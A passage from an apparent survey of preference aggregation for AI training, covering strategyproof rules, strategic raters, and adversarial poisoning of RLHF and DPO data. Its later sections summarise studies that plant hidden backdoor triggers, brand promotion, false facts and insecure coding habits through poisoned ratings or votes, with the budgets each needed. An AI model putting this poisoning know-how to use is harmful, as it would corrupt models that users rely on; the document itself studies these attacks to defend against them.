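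A method that always obeys one rater can choose badly, and so can a method that only ever chooses between two fixed answers. Suppose there are five raters, and the first method obeys one who gets a reward of 1 from answer A and 0.99 from answer B. The other four get almost nothing from A and 1 from B. The method picks A, for a total reward of about 1, although B would give a total of 4.99. With the second method, all five raters might want a third answer, and the two on offer might be worth almost nothing to any of them.

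A lottery doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each of the five raters has a different favourite that is worthless to the others, and all five share a second choice they like almost as much. The second choice is the best compromise, but picking a random rater's favourite again gives the group about 1 out of a possible 5. The full proof also covers lotteries that sometimes choose between two fixed answers.

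The bound describes each method's loss under the worst set of preferences, not its usual loss. If all raters agree, for example, obeying one of them causes no loss. The proof also assumes that raters can rank the answers in any order. Single-peaked preferences rule out many orders, which is why the theorem doesn't apply to the median on the caution scale.

### A median for reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore add assumptions under which a median works for reward models too. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first estimates each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons alone, along with a range of weights that would fit those comparisons reasonably well. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the rater's comparisons most probable.) It then takes the median across raters one feature at a time, unlike the geometric median, which treats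 all features together. Finally, it scores each candidate model by the worst result the ranges allow and picks the model with the best score.

Suppose three raters' weights on humour are 2, 0.5 and −1. The median is 0.5, so the method makes the model as humorous as it can. The rater at −1 could report −10 instead, but the median would still be 0.5. If the method added the weights, the same lie would change the total from 1.5 to −7.5 and remove the humour.

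The method needs three main assumptions:

- **Linear rewards.** Each rater's reward must be a weighted sum of features that the developer already knows.
- **Independent features.** The developer must be able to raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. Only the sign of each median then matters, and a rater can't give up ground on one feature to gain on another. Real answers often break this assumption, because adding detail tends to make an answer longer.
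- **Good coverage.** Each rater's comparisons must be informative about every model that training could produce. It isn't enough to learn about the best model, because a lie could steer training towards any of them.

If the developer knew the weights each rater had chosen to report, honesty would be exactly optimal. In practice the developer estimates them from noisy marks, and an estimate can have the wrong sign, so a rater may be able to gain by lying. The bound on this gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling n halves the bound. A rater may still exaggerate her true preference, but under the paper's assumptions this does no harm and can help by making the estimate more likely to have the right sign.

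The paper also concludes that the trained model approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. This seems too strong, because the proof assumes that the median of many raters' weights approaches their mean, which is true for symmetric preferences but not for lopsided ones. In the college-admissions example, mentioning the Pell Grant benefits customers by 1.2 points on average, but the median customer loses 1 point, so a median would leave the grant out however many customers take part.

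### Obeying one rater at random

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study the same problem without the noise. They assume each person reports a full set of weights directly, and they look for strategyproof ways to combine the reports.

One solution is to choose a person at random for each question and answer as that person would. A lie then affects the answer only when the liar is chosen, and it gives her a worse answer than the truth would have. The developer doesn't have to store a separate model for every person, because the paper proves that one model with some randomness in its answers can give everyone the same average benefit as this lottery, or come as close to it as the developer likes.

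Another solution is to hold a separate vote on each choice the model will face. Voters can only pick a side, so they cannot exaggerate. This is similar to taking a median for each choice.

The paper also finds that ordinary training on pooled comparisons becomes strategyproof in the limiting case where raters always mark the answer they prefer. This result depends on how the developer uses the scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the trained model will face the same pairs that the raters compared and will, in effect, choose each answer about as often as they did. A false mark for C then only makes C more common, which the liar dislikes. In the earlier example, the developer used only the highest-scoring answer, so two of the five raters gained by marking C over A, which lowered A's score and helped B. Reinforcement learning also pushes a model towards the highest scores, so the result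 probably doesn't carry over to it.

Obeying a random person can also reduce welfare, and the loss has no upper limit when a few people care strongly about something and a large majority cares slightly in the other direction. In the researchers' calculations on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers, the rule lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. In the kidney and food data, people mostly disagreed about how much things mattered rather than about which direction was better. The calculations didn't test whether the rule stops people from lying.

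### Raters who want influence

Some strategic raters may care less about the final model than about how much their opinion counts. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, model training that runs over many rounds. In each round, raters report a probability that one answer is better than another, and the developer averages the reports using a weight for each rater. The developer later finds out which answer customers actually preferred, and updates the weights:

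new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error of the rater's reports)

Here α controls how fast inaccurate raters lose weight. Each rater wants the largest possible total weight over all rounds.

Such a rater does best by reporting her true belief when she is scored by squared error. Suppose she believes answer A has a 60% chance of being the preferred one. If she reports 0.6, her expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she exaggerates to 0.8, it is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28, and she expects to lose more weight.

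Other scoring rules can reward exaggeration. Hao and Duan's follow-up paper, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), gives an example. A rater gets a weight of 1 if her report is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is between 0.2 and 0.5 away, and nothing otherwise. If her honest estimate is 0.6, she expects a weight of 0.3 for reporting it and 0.6 for reporting 0.8 or more.

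The follow-up also finds that methods in the style of Dawid and Skene, which estimate raters' accuracy from their agreement with one another, are not truthful in this setting, because raters can make themselves look reliable by siding with the majority.

Hao and Duan measure success by regret, which is the developer's squared error minus what it would have been had the developer followed the most accurate rater from the start. Under their rule, total regret grows at most with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average per round falls towards zero. With five raters, their formula limits this average to about 0.27 after 100 rounds and 0.027 after 10,000. With a plain mean or a median, average regret need not fall at all, because neither rule takes account of the raters' past accuracy.

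The 2024 paper went further and claimed that the median isn't truthful in this game. In its model, raters want the rule to select their own report, so they all move towards the same number, whatever they believe. This doesn't contradict Moulin, whose voters care about the result, not whose report produced it. The 2026 paper cites Moulin's result and bases its objection to the median on accuracy instead.

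Kleine Buening and colleagues consider it more realistic that raters care about what the final model does. A rater who wants a more cautious assistant might misreport to move the model now, even if she loses weight later, and the update rule doesn't guard against that. Even within the theoretical model, the proof of truthfulness covers only a rater's own weight, while her influence depends on her share of the total weight. The report that maximises one may not maximise the other.

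The rule also needs an outcome to check reports against. In the 2026 paper, the tasks have factual answers, such as whether a road was congested, and road sensors supply them after a delay. Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing has no such check. A developer also can't use a sensor to check raters' reports about how cautious an assistant should be.

### Do raters really do this?

The evidence that people rate strategically comes mostly from outside AI training. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an online experiment with a music recommender. Participants behaved differently depending on what they were told about how the algorithm worked and whether they would later get personal recommendations. In a survey afterwards, about 47% clearly described adapting their behaviour to influence the platforms they normally use, 28% said they didn't, and 25% gave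 ambiguous answers. An older study, *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021), inferred from users' anecdotes that some try to steer recommenders through likes and ratings.

These users were mostly shaping their own recommendations, so each click had a visible personal benefit. A paid rater is one of many people training a model for everyone, and may never use it. If one of 900 raters changes her report on the caution scale from 8 to 10, the mean moves by about 0.002. Most people probably wouldn't bother to lie for that, but an organised group might, or one of a few experts whose ratings carry a lot of weight.

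Hao and Duan cite two other kinds of behaviour. Many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, give false answers to screening questions about, for example, their experience or devices to get better-paid work. This shows that raters respond to incentives, but not that they try to steer models. Weather forecasters sometimes overstate the chance of rain, which Hao and Duan interpret as an attempt to gain influence over the final forecast. This is closer to strategic rating, but it comes from a different profession.

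None of these studies observed a paid rater misreporting to change how a language model behaves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says only that raters may be strategic or ideologically motivated. The lack of direct evidence doesn't show that the behaviour is rare, because a strategic rater's ratings can look just like those of an honest rater with different preferences. Researchers could test for it more directly by telling some raters how the developer combines their reports, telling others nothing, and comparing the ratings the two groups give to the same answers.

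## Raters who aim to corrupt the model

A strategic rater stops lying once lies no longer help her, but an adversarial rater has no reason to stop, because she wants to damage the model and honest ratings would improve it. A developer can still limit the harm her ratings do. How hard this is depends on what the rater wants, what she knows and how much of the data she controls.

### Goals, knowledge and budgets

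Some attackers want to make the model worse at everything. They could do this by always choosing the worse answer as the better one, but ordinary tests would soon show the damage. Others want one behaviour, such as praise for a company's products, and would rather leave the rest of the model as it is. The developer will then notice only if a test happens to cover that subject.

The hardest attacks to notice use a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor. The attacker teaches the model to misbehave when a prompt contains a certain word or phrase, and to behave normally otherwise. For example, an assistant might warn hikers about avalanches unless their question contains the phrase. Testers who don't know the phrase would find the problem only if they happened to use it.

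Attackers also differ in what they know. An ordinary user knows her own ratings and may know that the developer trains on them. Theorists usually assume that an attacker knows everything, because a defence that relies on secrecy fails when the secret leaks.

An attacker's budget is the number or share of ratings she can corrupt. What she can do to each rating also matters. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) distinguishes attackers who reverse the labels on existing comparisons from those who add their own. Adding comparisons gives an attacker more freedom because she can also choose what they are about.

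### The contamination model

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume a very powerful attacker. She inspects all N of a developer's comparisons and then changes up to εN of them in any way she likes, where ε is the contamination fraction. She can reverse the marks, replace the answers, or both. With 10,000 comparisons and ε = 0.01, she can rewrite any 100.

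The paper calls this the Huber contamination model, after the statistician Peter Huber. Statisticians usually reserve that name for a weaker attacker, whose bad data can't depend on which honest data the developer collected.

The definition doesn't depend on motive, so a guarantee against this attacker also covers careless and strategic raters, as long as all the bad ratings together make up at most a share ε of the data. The guarantee is pessimistic because it has to allow for the worst 100 changes that anyone could make.

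### What it takes to break a mean or a median

The nine raters' honest reports are 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8. Suppose attackers who want the assistant to give no warnings replace the most cautious raters and all report 0.

| Attackers | Reports they replace | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 5 | 5 |
| One | 8 | 4.11 | 4 |
| Four | 6, 6, 7, 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Five | 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 | 1.44 | 0 |

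The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of corrupted reports that can push its result arbitrarily far or, on a bounded scale, to any value. For the median of nine reports, it is five in nine, because five attackers are a majority and can set the median to whatever they choose. Four attackers can't push it below the lowest honest report or above the highest.

In the table, the mean moves less than the median with one or five attackers. The limits of the scale protect it, because replacing one report can move the mean by at most 10/9, or about 1.1. It would take nine attackers to bring the mean to 0. On a scale without limits, a single attacker could move the mean to any value. If she replaced the 8 with −1,000, the mean would drop to −107, while the median would still be 4.

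An attack below the breakdown point can still do serious damage, even when that point is high. Four attackers are one too few to break the median, yet they lower it from 5 to 2. It moves that far because the honest raters disagree. If all nine raters honestly wanted 5 and four of them attacked by reporting 0, the median would stay at 5 and the mean would fall to 2.78.

### Why chosen errors do more harm than random ones

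Learning theorists compared random and malicious errors long before anyone trained a language model on ratings. In *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988), Dana Angluin and Philip Laird studied a learner whose training labels are each flipped with the same probability. If that probability is below one half, the learner can become arbitrarily accurate given enough examples.

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Michael Kearns and Ming Li, 1993) models errors made by an attacker rather than by chance. The attacker can change a randomly selected share of the training examples into anything. In general, no learning method can keep its error rate on future cases to e or less if that share is e/(1 + e) or more. For a target error rate of 10%, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

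Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons from honest raters, 100 of them on medical questions, where every honest rater prefers the answer with a warning. An attacker adds 100 medical comparisons and picks the answer without the warning each time. The developer now sees 100 comparisons favoring each side, and would see the same data if honest raters disliked warnings and the attacker liked them. Whichever side the developer picks, the model may be wrong on all medical questions, which make up 10% of the honest comparisons. To do this, the attacker needed to supply 100 of the 1,100 comparisons, or 9.1%.

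Random errors at the same rate would flip about 9 of the 100 honest medical marks, leaving a clear majority of 91 to 9. The attacker does more damage because she puts all her errors into one subject and in the same direction, while random errors are spread across every subject. Collecting more data doesn't help against her if her share of it stays the same, because her marks and the honest ones increase equally and remain tied.

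The attacker in the contamination model is even stronger, because she chooses which honest marks to change. She can create the same tie by reversing 50 of the 100 medical marks, which is 5% of the original data. She needs to reverse fewer marks when honest raters are more evenly split. If they split 60 to 40 on medical warnings, reversing 10 marks is enough, or 1% of the data.

These are worst cases, and a developer with other evidence, such as ratings from a few trusted doctors, could use it to decide between the possibilities. But which marks an attacker reverses also matters in practice. Wang and colleagues reversed 5% of the marks in a safety dataset to make a language model write longer answers. The model's answers were longer than a clean model's on 73% of test prompts when they picked the marks carefully, and on 57% when they picked at random from the pairs in which the shorter answer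 had won. Both sets of reversals favoured longer answers, so the experiment compares a careful attacker with a careless one, not with ordinary noise. A safety test might also be less likely to reveal the careful attack, which raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 9.9%, while the careless one raised it to 13.7%.

### Trimming the data

Mandal and colleagues defend against their attacker mainly by trimming the data. If the contamination fraction is ε, the developer looks for the rewards that best fit some subset containing a share 1 − ε of the comparisons, and ignores the rest. Trying every subset would take too long, so the method starts with one subset and fits the rewards to it, then replaces it with the comparisons that those rewards fit best. It repeats this until the fit barely improves. If the attacker may also have tampered with the answers, the developer first filters out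 comparisons with unusual features.

The paper proves limits on how much worse the final model can be than the best one possible. If the comparisons are informative about every feature that affects the reward, the limit is roughly proportional to ε, so halving the contamination halves the limit. Under weaker conditions on the data, the limit grows with the square root or the fourth root of ε, so halving it requires cutting the contamination to a quarter or a sixteenth. In each case, part of the limit depends only on ε, so collecting more data doesn't reduce that part.

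The guarantees hold only if the dataset is large and each reward is a weighted sum of features that the developer already knows. The developer must also supply a value for ε. If she assumes 1% and the attacker controls 5%, the proof no longer applies.

The condition on informative data is probably the hardest to check. In the medical example, trimming can't determine which 100 marks to drop, because dropping the honest ones would leave an equally consistent dataset. The theorem for well-covered data excludes such cases by requiring a measure of coverage to be at least five times ε. In effect, honest raters must have given enough feedback on every feature to outweigh an attacker who directs all her corrupted feedback at that feature.

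Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a grid world and left a test on large language models for future work. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) later applied trimming to DPO, assuming that the attacker flips at most a fixed number of preference labels.

### Early experiments on preference data

Researchers have run their own attacks to try to find out how many bad ratings it takes to corrupt an actual language model, a number the theorems don't provide. The experiments of 2023 and 2024 used models that are now old and small, but they showed that a reward model is easier to corrupt than the language model that learns from it.

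Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a rater who writes her own prompts and tries to plant a hidden trigger that makes the model obey harmful requests. They altered part of an Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and trained Llama 2 models on it. With 212 comparisons (0.5%) altered, the smaller of two reward models scored the safer answer higher in only 42.5% of test pairs containing the trigger, down from 73.3%. Its accuracy on pairs without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack.

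The language model itself was harder to corrupt. The trigger worked only when about 5% of the comparisons were bad. An attack limited to one harmful subject worked at 3%, but it had little effect on other subjects. The attacker has less control over the language model because, during reinforcement learning, the reward model scores answers she has never rated. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF may resist poisoning because it already has to work with raters who often disagree. They thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker, although their set-up had no quality checks and used the attacker's prompts in both stages of training.

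In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen company, group or organisation in a positive or negative light, without any trigger. They added 3,500 comparisons to a dataset of 349,000 (1%) and 2,000 to one of 44,000 (4.6%). They also added some of the poisoned answers to the examples used to train the language model before reinforcement learning. Their criterion for success required the target to appear as intended in at least 10% of answers, and 18 of 24 attacks met it.

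In 10 of the 12 positive attacks, nearly every answer praised the target, even when the question had nothing to do with it. Users would surely notice an assistant that brings up Coca-Cola in every conversation, but the reward models' accuracy on clean comparisons didn't change, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the attack. Negative attacks were less reliable, and in five of them the target appeared as intended in 3% of answers or fewer.

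*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the smallest number of preference labels an attacker must reverse to steer a reward model to a given target, and shows that some existing attacks reverse more labels than they need to.

### Attacks through ordinary votes

Anyone with an account can click thumbs-up, so an attacker doesn't need to get hired as a rater. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what a malicious user could do. The simulated attacker could choose her prompts and votes, but the model wrote all the answers. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples of feedback, 200 of them from the attacker.

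One goal was to make the model present an invented animal as real. Before the attack, the model chose the false claim in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards, it chose the false claim in 51% to 65% of them, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

The effect was limited, because the model mostly gave its original answer when the question came without options. Even after training on 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker, it repeated false claims in only 16% of open answers. The attack was much better at encouraging an insecure programming habit. With 200 poisoned examples, the model skipped a standard security check in 60% of its programs. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen something a model already tends to do than to change facts it has already learned.

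Most of these results come from KTO, a training method that learns from votes on single answers. With DPO, the paper reports 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open answers. These effects look much weaker than those with KTO, though the paper calls them comparable. The experiments also used openly available models, and a commercial developer may filter votes in ways that outsiders can't see.

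### Does the number or the share matter?

If an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data, a developer can make the attack harder by collecting more honest ratings. If she needs a fixed number of ratings, collecting more honest ones won't help, and a larger service may even make hers harder to detect.

The best-known evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of examples comes from documents, not ratings. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest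 model's training text.

The study found the same pattern when finished models were trained further on examples of good and bad answers. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. But a rater can only choose between answers, while a person who plants a document or an example writes the text that the model learns to imitate. The study also tested a narrow set of triggers, and it didn't test whether triggers planted at the start would survive the rest of a realistic training process.

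Hillel and colleagues found a similar effect with votes. In their test with false financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time without an attack and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones.

In some settings, theory suggests the opposite. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker who adds comparisons needs a number proportional to the size of the dataset. Their own analysis of reversed marks in a simplified version of DPO helps explain why. As in reward-model training, each mark pushes the model with a weight equal to the probability the model assigns to the opposite mark. Reversing a mark removes a push one way and adds a push the other way, and the two weights add up to 1 whatever probabilities the model currently assigns.

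Each reversal thus has a limited effect, so the attacker needs enough of them to cancel the honest data's effect against her goal. If the amount of honest data doubles and the preferences in it stay the same, that opposing effect doubles, and so does the smallest number of reversals that could work.

This suggests that the results differ because some attacks compete with much more honest feedback than others. An attacker who wants fewer avalanche warnings has to outvote everyone who wants them, so her share of the ratings matters. If she instead plants a secret phrase, she has almost nobody to outvote, because honest raters' prompts don't contain it, and the number of her examples matters more than their share. The same may be true of attacks that promote an invented animal or a specific false headline, since few honest ratings mention either. Hillel and colleagues give much the same explanation,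 that most clean feedback is unrelated to the attacker's claim and so can't cancel it.

The evidence on ratings is still mixed. Rando and Tramèr also used a trigger, and they concluded that the share of bad comparisons mattered more than the number. Their attack worked less well when the model trained twice on data with 3% bad comparisons than when it trained once on data with 5%. But they didn't run the more direct test of adding honest comparisons while keeping the number of bad ones fixed.

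### Other defences

A developer can screen ratings before training, but the bad ones may look ordinary. Rando and Tramèr point out that safety datasets deliberately include harmful prompts, so a filter can't simply remove them. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their poisoned answers closely resembled the real ones in wording and meaning, so they considered detection ineffective. Identifying the attacker is also difficult, because she can rate honestly on everything except her target.

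Another approach is to control where the data comes from, which security researchers call provenance. Baumgärtner and colleagues took answers from their corrupted language models and let a clean reward model choose among them. It rarely chose an answer with the attacker's message until most of the available answers contained it. They therefore recommend getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the language model's examples, so that an attacker would have to corrupt both sources. The test was partial because they didn't retrain the language model on the clean reward model's choices.

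Developers can also have different people write the prompts and rate the answers, as Rando and Tramèr suggest. In the dataset they used, the same person did both, which allowed their attacker to connect a trigger with a bad rating. A developer who trains on user votes could similarly ask a second person to judge an answer before using the vote, though this would be expensive at scale.

A developer can limit how many votes an attacker contributes by capping the number used from each account. If the cap is five, an attacker who needs 200 votes needs 40 accounts. This helps only if accounts are hard to create in bulk. The cap should be a number of votes rather than a share of the data, because a fixed share allows more votes as the service grows, and some attacks may need only a few hundred.

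Some protection can come after training. Souly and colleagues kept training a corrupted model on clean text and found that its response to the trigger slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had planted the trigger. They also recommend searching finished models for hidden triggers.

A developer can try to compute a guarantee against a particular kind of attack. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops such guarantees, called certificates, for training that continues as data arrives, where the attacker can adapt to what the model has learned so far. The paper applies the method to ratings of helpfulness and correctness, using a reward model that is a weighted sum of features from an older language model. The reward models for current assistants are far more complicated, and a certificate for the simple model doesn't carry over to them.

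## Resisting attackers and discouraging lies are different properties

If the median sets the result on the caution scale, raters with single-peaked preferences can't gain by misreporting, and attackers need a majority of the reports to set the result wherever they like. Some other rules have only one of these advantages. A rule can hold up well against attackers and still reward lying, or let a single attacker decide the result even though it never rewards lying.

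### A robust rule that rewards lying

Developers usually care about several qualities, such as how cautious an assistant is and how long its answers are. If each rater reports a preferred level of these two qualities, each report is a point on a plane. One way to combine the points is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. With only one quality, it is the ordinary median.

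El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, explain the geometric median in terms of forces. Each rater pulls the result towards their own report with the same strength, however far away it is, and the result settles where the pulls cancel out, so a colluding minority can't take control. If four of nine raters try to drag the result far away, the other five pull back in almost the same direction, and their combined pull is stronger.

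A minority can still do some harm. *MAC Advice for Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Barak, Gupta and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) gives a limit on it. If an attacker changes a share δ of the reports, the total distance from the result to the original reports is at most 1 + 4δ/(1 − 2δ) times the smallest possible total. The limit is 1.5 times when δ is 10%, 4 times at 30% and 9 times at 40%. An attacker can also move the result further when the honest raters disagree more.

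The geometric median is robust, but raters can gain by lying about their preferences. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show this with an example of three raters, to which the numbers here are added for illustration. The first rater wants caution 2 and length 0, the shortest possible answer. The second wants caution 6 and length 0. The third wants caution 4 and length 1,000, so he always pulls the median almost straight towards longer answers.

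Three equal pulls cancel only if they point 120 degrees apart, which puts the result at caution 4 and length 1.15, a distance of 2.31 from what the second rater wants. If she reports caution 8 instead of 6, the result moves to caution 5 and length 1.73, which is only 2 away. She accepts slightly longer answers in exchange for a full point of caution. Honest reporting leaves the result about 1.15 times as far from her favourite as lying does.

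El-Mhamdi and colleagues use this ratio to measure how much a rater can gain by lying. A rule is α-strategyproof if the result when a rater is honest is never more than 1 + α times as far from their favourite as the result of their best lie. They proved that with two or more qualities, the geometric median isn't α-strategyproof for any α, however large.

The worst cases arise when raters disagree strongly about one quality and hardly at all about another. Suppose they are far apart on caution but nearly agree on length. A small change in caution barely alters the direction of anyone's pull, so one extra pull moves the result easily, whereas a small change in length makes all of them pull back. A rater has only one unit of pull, and if she reports honestly, some of it goes into length, where it achieves little. She may do better with a report that puts more of it into caution.

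### Large populations and the feared spiral

The prospects are better with many raters. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that the gain from lying then almost certainly stays below a fixed limit, provided that the other raters' reports are independent draws from a smooth distribution with at least five qualities. The limit depends on a ratio Λ, which is how many times further one rater's pull moves the result in the easiest direction than in the hardest. If Λ is 1, lying gains nothing. Otherwise the guaranteed limit is no better than a factor of

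(1 + Λ) / (2√Λ)

which is 1.25 when Λ is 4 and 5.05 when Λ is 100. The guarantee is weaker still for a rater who cares most about the quality that divides people.

The factor of 5 is a ratio of distances. One rater among many can move the result only a tiny distance, so she can bring it five times closer to her favourite only if the two were already very near each other. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also note that large gains require the rater's favourite to lie in a very precise place, and they think strong incentives to lie are unlikely in practice. An organised group has more to gain. El-Mhamdi and colleagues simulated 5,000 strategic raters with the same favourite against 500,000 others, and the group gained more from lying when the disagreement was more lopsided.

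They are more worried about what happens if everyone lies. Each strategic rater does best to shift her report towards the quality that already divides people. This makes the reports look even more divided on that quality, which gives the next rater a stronger reason to do the same. Eventually, raters might ignore everything except the most polarised quality. A developer could then learn a lot about how people disagree over caution without learning which answers they find clear.

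This is a plausible consequence of the proof, but nobody has shown that it would happen. The simulation had one group respond to fixed reports, so it couldn't show a spiral. Raters would also need to know which quality divides the others, and the gains may be too small for them to bother.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest reducing every rater's influence on the qualities that polarise raters, which can remove the incentive to lie if the developer chooses the right weights. They leave open whether such weights always exist and how to compute them.

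A simpler solution is to take the median of each quality separately, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do with reward weights. In the three-rater example, this gives caution 4 and length 0, and the second rater can't improve on it by lying. A minority of attackers can't push the result outside the honest range on any quality, so this rule both resists attackers and discourages lies. According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, earlier work showed that with two qualities, variants of this rule are the only strategyproof rules that treat raters equally and never jump when a report changes slightly.

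With the coordinate-wise median, groups of raters can sometimes gain by lying together, and the result may be a combination that makes no sense. If three people divide a budget between three projects and each gives everything to a different one, the median for every project is zero and the money goes unspent. The geometric median gives each project a third.

### Truthful rules that one attacker can seize

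A developer with nine raters could set the assistant's caution to whatever one fixed rater reports. That rater gets what he wants by being honest, and the other eight can't affect the result, so nobody gains by lying. But an attacker who gets his job or steals his password controls the assistant's caution completely, no matter how many other raters there are. Such rules matter because Kleine Buening and colleagues' impossibility result leaves few other strategyproof training methods unless the developer can restrict what raters may want.

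A rule can treat all raters equally and still have the same weakness. A developer who worries about safety might use the most cautious report, which is 8 in the example with nine raters. The rater who reports 8 gets the level she wants. The others want less caution, but any report up to 8 changes nothing, and a report above 8 makes the result worse for them. The rule is therefore strategyproof for single-peaked preferences. But one attacker who wants a useless assistant can get it by reporting 10, and a careless rater who clicks 10 by mistake has the same effect.

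A similar case arises in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders have no reason to lie, because bidding what the item is worth to them is best whatever the others do. But Eliaz (2002) points out in *Fault Tolerant Implementation* that one person who bids far too much, by mistake or out of malice, is enough to send the item to the wrong buyer.

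The lottery that Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed, which picks a random rater for each question, falls between these extremes. One attacker among nine raters decides roughly one in nine questions. This limits the average harm, but an assistant that gives dangerous advice in a ninth of its answers is still unusable.

| Rule | Can a rater gain by lying? | How many of nine raters can set the result? |
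| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | Yes | One, if the scale has no ends |
| Geometric median of two or more qualities | Yes | Five |
| One fixed rater | No | One |
| Most cautious report | No, if preferences are single-peaked | One, if they want more caution |
| Median of one quality | No, if preferences are single-peaked | Five |
| Separate median for each quality | No, if preferences are single-peaked on each quality separately | Five |

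### The attacker who tells the truth

Strategyproofness guarantees that each person does best by reporting the result they want. It doesn't stop attackers from influencing the result, even when the rule is the median. If an attacker wants an assistant that never warns anyone, her best report is 0, and the median counts it like any other. The four attackers who brought the median down to 2 in the earlier example didn't have to lie about what they wanted.

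Economists would call her report truthful, because it states the result she wants. It still isn't honest, because she is trying to steer the model. If she weren't, she might say that a good assistant would be at 5. A strategyproof rule rewards her for revealing her goal, whether or not the goal is acceptable.

The property does limit her influence a little, because exaggerating gains her nothing. But the limit applies to each report separately, so it doesn't stop her if she controls most of the accounts.

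Some people also have goals that the scale doesn't include. In Eliaz's reading of one Israeli election, many Arab voters preferred Ehud Barak to Ariel Sharon but stayed home to punish Barak, even though this helped Sharon. Similarly, a rater might sabotage a model to embarrass the company that underpaid him, whatever he thinks of the model. Strategyproofness gives him no reason to be honest, because it concerns only his preferences among the results that training can produce.

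### Can a worst-case model cover everyone?

If incentives can't stop attackers, perhaps a developer should prepare for attackers and forget about incentives. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A guarantee against an attacker who can change a share ε of the data in any way holds whatever the motive for the changes.
2. The bad ratings from noisy and strategic raters fit within that share.
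3. One defence against attackers is therefore enough.

The first premise is true, because the contamination model makes no assumption about motive.

The second premise is often false. Liang and colleagues cite studies that put noise in preference data at 20% to 40%. If a developer set ε at 1% because few raters are malicious, that value would be too low by a factor of at least 20. Setting ε at 40% would make the premise true but weaken the guarantee. For the geometric median, Barak and colleagues' bound would then allow a total distance of up to 9 times the minimum.

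Strategic raters can violate the premise even more completely. If the nine raters know that the developer will take the mean, all of them except the one at 5 can gain by lying. No robust method can recover the honest result when an attacker may have replaced eight of the nine reports.

The standard model of faults in computer networks treats every departure from the rules as a fault and assumes a maximum number of faults. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) argues that no such maximum can be justified when every participant may benefit from breaking the rules.

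The share of bad ratings also depends on which rule the developer chooses. If the developer replaces the mean with the median, the eight raters lose their reason to lie, and strategic raters no longer count toward ε. The second premise then holds, but only because the median is strategyproof as well as robust, so the developer still needs both properties.

Developers usually can't know an individual rater's motives, since any kind of rater can give the same rating. One argument for treating everyone as a possible attacker relies on this uncertainty and on the claim that caution has little downside. But a developer may know something about groups. Named experts under contract don't pose the same risk of attack as free accounts created last night. It may also be clear that everyone can gain by lying under a particular rule, even if nobody can tell who will.

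How much a developer loses by guarding against attackers depends on the method. With the median on a single scale, the loss is often small, because the developer doesn't have to guess how many attackers there are. But a method that drops the most extreme ratings also drops honest ones. In the Pell Grant example, a developer who drops the highest and lowest of five customers' ratings to guard against an attacker drops the rating of the one customer who gains from the advice, and the average benefit falls from 1.2 points to −1.

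Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, make a related argument about classifiers whose opponents alter the inputs. The usual defence trains a classifier against the alterations that would hurt it most. They argue that this makes classifiers needlessly conservative, and propose training against a set of goals that opponents might plausibly have. If the set contains every possible goal, their method becomes the usual defence. In their experiments, even a little knowledge of opponents' goals could help, though the benefit depended on how those goals related to the task.

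They didn't test ratings, so their results don't show how much a developer would gain by making weaker assumptions about raters. But the results undermine the general claim that preparing for the worst has no downside. A developer who is unsure of raters' motives has good reason to limit what attackers can do, but not to choose a rule that rewards everyone else for lying.

### Systems with all kinds of people

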